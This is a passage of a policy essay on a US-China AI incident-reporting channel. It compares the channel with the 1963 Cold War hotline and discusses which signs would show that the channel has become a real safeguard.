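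The more serious difficulty is that Chinese companies might not wait. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, their models could complete tasks about 45% longer by the end of a 60-day wait and about 75% longer by the end of a 90-day one. A company with a year's lead could accept that once, but it would find repeated waits much harder unless Chinese companies waited too, and only the two governments could arrange that.

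### A hotline or cheap talk

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The real hotline was a teleprinter link that opened in 1963. It came out of the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbors. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to help the ship. An AI alert would have the same purpose of explaining something that looks like an attack before the other side reacts.

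The hotline also shows that details can come later. In 1971, eight years after setting it up, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk war. The AI channel lacks an equivalent threshold.

But the hotline was more concrete from the start. The two governments signed a memorandum with an annex specifying the cables, radio backup, machines and encryption, and the line was running ten weeks later. More than ten weeks after the White House summit, neither Trump's government nor Xi's has published anything comparable. The hotline also connected two governments that controlled their own weapons, while AI incidents begin inside companies.

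Skeptics argue that a government set on winning the race would agree to everything on the list, because none of it slows the work or reveals a secret. By the logic of costly signals, the agreements are therefore almost no evidence of what either leader intends. I think that is right, but the channel is still useful because a warning can prevent a misunderstanding between two governments that both mean to win.

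The plainest signs that the channel is becoming a real safeguard would be a published threshold and named staff. A rule in each country requiring companies to report incidents to their government would be better evidence, because companies would resist it. So would an actual alert, or even a detailed private account of the 2026 break-ins, because either would mean admitting a failure to a rival. The test of the military promise is whether both sides publish it in the same words. The two armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and it will be easy to check whether they have done so.

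The hardest test of the AI talks is whether they survive a dispute between the United States and China. Trump and Xi could meet again at the Miami G20 summit, and the trade truce expires a few weeks later. If the truce breaks down and the AI talks continue, the two governments will have shown that they value them for their own sake.
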